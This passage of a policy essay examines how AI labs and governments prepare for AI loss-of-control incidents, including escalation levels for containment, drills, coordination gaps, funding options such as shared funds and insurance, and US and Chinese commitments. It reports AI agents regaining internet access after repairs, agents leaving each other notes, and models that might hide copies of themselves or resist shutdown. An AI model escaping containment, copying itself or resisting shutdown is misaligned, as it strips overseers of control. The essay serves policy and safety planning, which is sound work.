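Legal requirements explain some other changes better. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Yet four of the five weakened their promises to pause, which SB 53 doesn't require frameworks to include.

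Laws have not affected all labs equally. Mistral, a French company subject to the EU's rules, had not published a safety framework when the Institute collected its evidence.

The federal practices also had more than one cause. They came after a summer of break-ins, and their warning about agents leaving each other notes closely matches what OpenAI's agents did. But the government had started work before those events. On 14 May, ten days before the first post on the wiki, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented plans for handling AI incidents at a workshop in *AI Incident Management*, citing instructions in the administration's AI Action Plan.

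| Change | Routine value to the lab | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 companies report capabilities | High | Competition for customers |
| Twelve companies publish safety policies | Low | Low cost, imitation, expected laws |
| Four labs weaken promises to pause | Almost none | Competition, high cost, weak regulation |
| OpenAI adopts a disclosure process | Low | Exposure, a recent breach, fear of regulation |
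| OpenAI extends monitoring to its tests | Some | A recent breach, pressure from lawmakers |

In the first row, routine value can't be separated from competition, because labs report capabilities to compete. The second and fourth rows show that labs sometimes adopt measures with little everyday return. The third fits the thesis but also fits the simpler rule that labs drop promises when keeping them would be very expensive. Most of these measures differ in cost, visibility and legal status as well as in routine value, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause.

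Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not that of agents in its cybersecurity tests, where monitoring probably had less routine value. This is the best comparison because the company, technology, laws and competitors were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference.

This supports a modest version of the thesis, in which routine value affects where a lab first installs a measure, and an incident can lead the lab to extend it to places where it had seemed unprofitable. But this is only one case, and the original gap might have been an oversight. Auditors could check whether the pattern is general by asking each lab when it introduced a measure, which teams used it and when its use ended. The Future of Life Institute already surveys labs twice a year and could add those questions to the next one.

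## Paying for measures with no everyday return

If a lab chooses where to first install safety measures by their routine value, it may never install some of them, because they would earn it almost nothing in an ordinary year. A lab that lost control of a model would need plans it had already agreed with others, practice using those plans, contacts it could reach at any hour, and staff and chips free to help.

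### Plans for losing control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. (For cases where it would be impossible, the paper recommends only preparation beforehand, such as power plants that people can always shut down by hand.)

The right response depends on whether the AI resists attempts to stop it. In an accident, automated systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene, and disconnecting them would end the problem. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for such accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. If the AI resists, officials would take deliberate, increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

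| Level | If the AI resists | If it is an accident | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor it more closely and isolate it | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Mostly the lab |
| 1 | Shut down computing clusters and parts of the network | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Governments, cloud and network companies |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries | National leaders |

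Labs have everyday reasons to build much of level 0, because a kill switch also stops a faulty job. Labs can't carry out levels 1 and 2 on their own, and neither level has any use in a normal year.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a level when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the containment would do. In practice, officials would have to act on the probability that the threat is real. Suppose shutting down a cloud region would cost $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the threat is real. The shutdown is worth ordering if that probability exceeds 4%. If backups at local hospitals and banks cut the cost to $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%. Gruetzemacher wants countries to protect their food, medicine and power supplies partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that they know people can survive.

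In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear, agreed point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write procedures for escalating an incident, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

Containment also has to last long enough, because a model might hide copies of itself on other machines that could restart when officials restore the network. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July 2026. After it repaired its repository and restarted its tests, agents got back onto the internet within about a day.

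### Drills, contacts and reserves

Exercises with government officials show why a written plan needs practice. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals launched cyberattacks using FlowGPT, an imaginary model backed by the ministers' own government. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. When a competitor then released an equally capable model with open weights, they lost their leverage over the first developer.

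*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an American exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. A joint drill with a real lab would test more, such as whether the lab's night shift knows whom to call and can stop the right jobs. Rival labs should take part because a fault in one lab's models may also exist in the others'. But a drill takes engineers away from products and exposes a lab's weaknesses to competitors and regulators.

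Contacts between labs and governments cost much less. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with lab employees, and auditors inside labs, modelled on the inspectors who work at nuclear plants. A list of phone numbers costs almost nothing, yet OpenAI reported its breach of an Australian government portal to a general public inbox. Governments also need information before an emergency. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that they can't plan properly for containment while labs are secretive about how much AI research they have handed over to AI agents.

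Reserves of staff and chips probably cost the most. Keeping two specialists on duty at all hours, including holidays, takes about ten employees. Setting aside 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $17.5 million a year. A lab can avoid much of the chip expense by interrupting a training run when it needs chips, but this won't work if the emergency is in the same cluster. Staff would then need separate machines, for example to search transcripts for other escaped agents while they shut down everything else.

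### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies would neglect this kind of preparation. The argument has four premises:

1. Prevention will sometimes fail, even if it is 99% reliable.
2. No single organisation controls everything a good response needs, so labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments have to coordinate.
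3. The benefits of coordination reach almost everyone, while the costs fall on the few who must slow down, restrict their products or keep capacity on standby.
4. Each company therefore does better by leaving the expense to others.

If all four premises are true, companies will spend too little on shared response capacity. The 2026 break-ins support the premise that prevention sometimes fails. Labs clearly need to coordinate at Gruetzemacher's levels 1 and 2, though a lab can handle many level 0 incidents itself. The premise about costs is convincing for reserves but weak for cheap measures, and Mengesha accepts that sharing plans with each other costs little.

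The premise that companies will leave the expense to others depends on how many companies there are. Someone in a large group can contribute nothing to a flood wall without being noticed, but if one of six leading labs refuses to join a drill, the other five will know and can refuse to help it later. Frontier labs might therefore cooperate more easily than a large industry would.

Mengesha gives other reasons for labs to hold back. A vague plan leaves managers free to bargain with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty also discourages cooperation. In climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players contributed too little when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they preferred to cooperate.

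Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of scenarios. For each scenario, labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file what they would do, what would trigger that response and what resources they had committed. The registry's staff could then spot two companies relying on the same backup, or a necessary step that nobody had planned to take.

### What other industries built

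Nuclear operators, pandemic planners and power companies have all built some of the capacity that Mengesha expects people to neglect.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. Federal regulators also began requiring emergency exercises with state and local authorities every two years. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, regulators ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power. The industry opened shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can deliver pumps and generators to any American plant within 24 hours.

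For pandemics, the International Health Regulations require countries to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Countries adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Most missed the original 2012 deadline for building the required laboratories and other capacity. Mengesha also acknowledges that practice has lagged behind these commitments.

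Each American infrastructure sector has a federal agency that brings owners together and shares information. Power companies went further in 2006 by starting a programme to share spare transformers. If a terrorist attack destroys one member's transformers, the others have to sell it their spares. Private companies joined voluntarily, even though the programme is useful almost only in a catastrophe. But many of them are local monopolies that can pass approved costs on to customers, which an AI lab with five strong rivals can't easily do.

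These cases support Mengesha's prediction of underfunding before a disaster, since most of the capacity came after Three Mile Island, SARS, the 11 September attacks or Fukushima. They also show that companies and governments can overcome this underfunding, usually with a legal duty. They are not a fair sample, because Mengesha was looking for precedents and so chose fields that had built capacity.

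A shared system isn't guaranteed to work. Mengesha praises the international scale for rating nuclear accidents because it lets different organisations interpret an event quickly. But Japan first rated Fukushima a 4, then a 5, and took a month to raise it to 7, the highest level.

### Whether routine benefits crowd out the rest

A critic could use this to argue against promoting safety through everyday savings. A safety team gets limited attention from a lab's board. If it uses that attention to argue for rollback and compute accounting, it is asking for things that the product and finance teams would probably have funded anyway. The lab then has a long list of safety measures and looks prepared, but nobody has asked for money for a joint drill.

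A safety team can do more good by arguing for the less valuable of two measures if the lab would adopt the other one anyway. Suppose that better rollback has a crisis value of $20 million a year and the lab would adopt it next year without being asked. A joint drill has a crisis value of only $5 million a year, but the lab will hold one only if the safety team argues for it. Arguing for rollback brings it forward by one year, which is worth $20 million. Arguing for the drill gains $5 million every year, so it does more good if the lab keeps up the drills for more than four years.

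Looking prepared is also fairly easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia 75% for its incident procedures and quoted a passage about safety drills, rollback and warnings to other developers. The passage explains why regular drills are useful but gives no date or result for any drill.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that dedicated measures depend on routine ones. Shutting down every copy of a model requires good compute accounting, and a hotline helps only after somebody notices the incident. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential against loss of control, though perhaps insufficient. Staff also find faults in routine systems by using them every week, whereas a system kept for emergencies may fail the first time anyone needs it.

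Fukushima's oldest reactor had an emergency cooling system of this kind, and its operators had almost no experience using it. When the tsunami cut the power, a safety feature closed the system's valves, but managers believed for hours that the system was still cooling the reactor. Gruetzemacher recommends that an AI's circuit breaker should disconnect the AI by default if the breaker fails. That is sensible, but Fukushima's valves also moved to a position that designers had considered safe, so labs should test the default.

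The reply is a good reason to build routine systems first, but it doesn't answer the complaint about attention, because ordinary use won't show whether two rival labs can warn each other outside working hours. No study appears to have tested whether, at AI labs, routine measures draw attention away from those with no everyday return. Still, a safety team could reduce the risk with little effort by letting product and finance managers argue for the measures that save them money, and using its own time with the board to argue for the rest.

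### Who could pay

| Method | Who bears the cost | Evidence from other fields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Labs, then their customers and investors | Nuclear plants hold required exercises | Labs may do the minimum |
| Outside auditors | Usually the lab | Independent payment made pollution audits more honest | Auditors find gaps but don't fill them |
| Shared fund | Every member | Vaccine makers and oil companies have paid into shared preparations | Companies outside can benefit for free |
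| Insurance | Labs, through premiums | Nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident | Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes |
| Liability | The lab at fault, until its money runs out | Little for catastrophes this large | Victims or taxpayers bear the rest |

Legal duties prevent any lab from saving money by refusing measures that its rivals pay for. Voluntary promises are less reliable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 20 AI companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so. Publishing a document is much cheaper than keeping chips in reserve. California's and New York's laws require frameworks and incident reports but not joint drills. New York will fine repeat violators up to $3 million, three times California's maximum but far less than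 the $17.5 million reserve.

Auditors can check whether a lab has prepared, but a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a flattering report. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

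Shared funds work best when members get something in return. Vaccine makers and other companies that use the World Health Organization's flu monitoring network together contribute $28 million a year, partly for pandemic preparedness. They need the network's virus samples and data for their ordinary products, so its everyday usefulness to them helps fund preparation for a crisis.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to build equipment for capping a leaking undersea well. American regulators then required companies drilling in deep water to show that they had access to such equipment, which made it hard for a company to benefit without contributing. Six AI labs could split the cost of a $60 million response centre at $10 million each. If one lab left, the other five would pay $12 million each, and the lab that left would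 still get much of the protection.

Insurance can make companies care about their rivals' mistakes. Each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. This money compensates victims, so it only indirectly encourages operators to prepare.

Mengesha suggests bonds as another option. A lab would deposit money and lose it if it failed to act when one of its own declared triggers was met. But a lab could protect its deposit by declaring triggers that are unlikely to be met, so someone else would have to review the triggers.

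**Liability** raises s, the lab's own share of the losses, without anyone having to specify a drill or a reserve. But it can't make a lab pay more than it is worth, and courts would take years to decide who was at fault. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found limited optimism about their feasibility. The experts answered in early 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

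Combining a legal duty with a shared fund seems the most promising approach. The law would require every frontier lab to join regular drills and have access to a common reserve. The labs would share the cost, and auditors whom the labs did not choose would check the results. Oil and nuclear companies have already used much of this arrangement. Insurance and liability could add to it, but neither would ensure that anyone had practised before the first disaster.

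### The American deadlines

The United States has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

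- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. The White House says the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

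Controls like these might have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, and the deadlines could make labs install them sooner. But labs already have everyday reasons to want these controls. None of the dated commitments requires a joint drill, a reserve or a channel between rivals, which labs have the least reason to fund on their own. If each company picks its own auditor, as the wording suggests, the experience in Gujarat is also a reason for caution about the audits.

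Other federal work may fill some of the gaps. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). NIST's early November announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities as future work.

### China's four phases

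China has added AI to an emergency system it built for other disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI into ten types and four severity levels. The guidelines use the four phases of China's emergency response law, and Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase.

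| Phase | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability; open channels between labs and government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for AI copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Restrict access to the model, including inside the lab; report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blaming individuals; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

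Preparing for AI emergencies with measures that are also useful in normal times partly solves the funding problem, because AI emergencies and yearly disasters share officials, plans and communications. Officials who handle floods each summer get practice at coordinating agencies, much as flu campaigns give health workers practice for a pandemic. But handling floods doesn't prepare them to find every running copy of a model, so they would still need separate drills for AI.

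The AI part of the system is also less developed than the rest. The September guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their proposals focus on the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

China responded quickly to a smaller problem in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. They only had to tell organisations under state control to limit their use of a program, whereas in a loss of control they would have to find copies that nobody had admitted to running.
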